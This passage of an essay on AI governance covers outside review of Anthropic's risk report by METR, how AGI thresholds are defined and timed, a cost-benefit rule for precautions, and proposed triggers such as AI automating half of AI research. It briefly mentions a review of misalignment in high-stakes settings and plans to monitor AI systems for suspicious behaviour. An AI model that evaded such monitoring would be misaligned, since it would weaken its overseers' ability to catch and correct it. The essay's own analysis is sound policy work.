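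Outside reviewers can provide one only on the terms they are given. For its October 2026 review of another part of the August risk report, METR worked from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic did not use that right and made no redactions. For the November reviews, METR had much more access and the right to disclose that redactions had been made. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews and has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is better than leaving everything to management, though reviewers still depend on the company for evidence.

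Governments also have an interest in the definition, since a broad one gives a regulator more authority, while a government that hopes to attract AI companies may prefer a narrow one. But voters and courts can challenge a statute in ways they cannot challenge a company policy.

The line between company frameworks and law is becoming less clear. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators can benefit from the companies' technical knowledge, but they may also copy the companies' blind spots into law. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that buy AI systems designed elsewhere and accept the definitions that come with them. Such a country needs people who can test an imported threshold, and the legal power to replace it. It can use someone else's definition of AGI for some purposes, but it should be able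 to explain why it chose that definition.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

Sarma and colleagues describe the harms of mistiming a threshold. If it takes effect too late, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise during a crisis. If it takes effect too early, small companies may struggle with costs that large ones can afford, open-source developers may give up, and people may lose tools that would have helped them defend against attacks. The damage from acting late is easier to see, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. But Sarma and colleagues warn that a sufficiently terrible scenario can justify almost any precaution.

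A simple calculation shows why one trigger should not control every response. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* should the dangerous ability exist, it is worthwhile when the probability of that ability, *p*, satisfies

p > C / L

Suppose the loss would be $10 billion. Extra monitoring that costs $20 million is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 0.2%, but withholding a model at a cost of $3 billion is worthwhile only above 30%. A company could therefore start monitoring based on a forecast and wait for test results before it withholds the model. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real loss to within a factor of ten, but the order of the responses does not depend on the exact numbers.

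Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar division. Security rules should respond to demonstrated abilities and take into account whether an ability helps attackers more than defenders. Help for workers can respond to job losses and changes in productivity, which may come years later. Some investments, such as government staff who can test AI systems, are worthwhile no matter when AGI arrives. The researchers consider annual assessments too slow for fast-moving risks and want several indicators tracked continuously.

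Their two triggers for revising long-term plans are AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI automating half of AI research. Both triggers avoid the word "AGI" and describe abilities with obvious consequences, but they still need more detail before anyone could put them in a law.

If time horizons keep doubling at the recent pace from Astra's horizon of one work week, the best models should reach the software trigger's two weeks within months at a 50% success rate, and later at 80%. The trigger therefore needs a success rate, as well as rules about the harness and how much a system may spend.

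"Half of AI research" is even harder to measure. Suppose a laboratory's AI writes all the code, which used to take up 40% of its researchers' time, and people still choose every experiment and interpret the results. AI has automated 40% of the work if we measure by hours. The figure might be 80% if we count separate tasks and coding involves many small ones, or 10% if we measure influence on which discoveries the laboratory makes. Sarma and colleagues want companies to develop standard ways of measuring this internally, but recognise that each company has reasons not to go first, since the figures could help rivals or attract regulators. They suggest voluntary commitments or agreements arranged by governments.

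A threshold also needs to specify what happens once it is met. Anthropic's policy includes plans for after AI begins to accelerate research, such as recording all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and assessing alignment more systematically. The company also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them alone. When it announced in November that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner.
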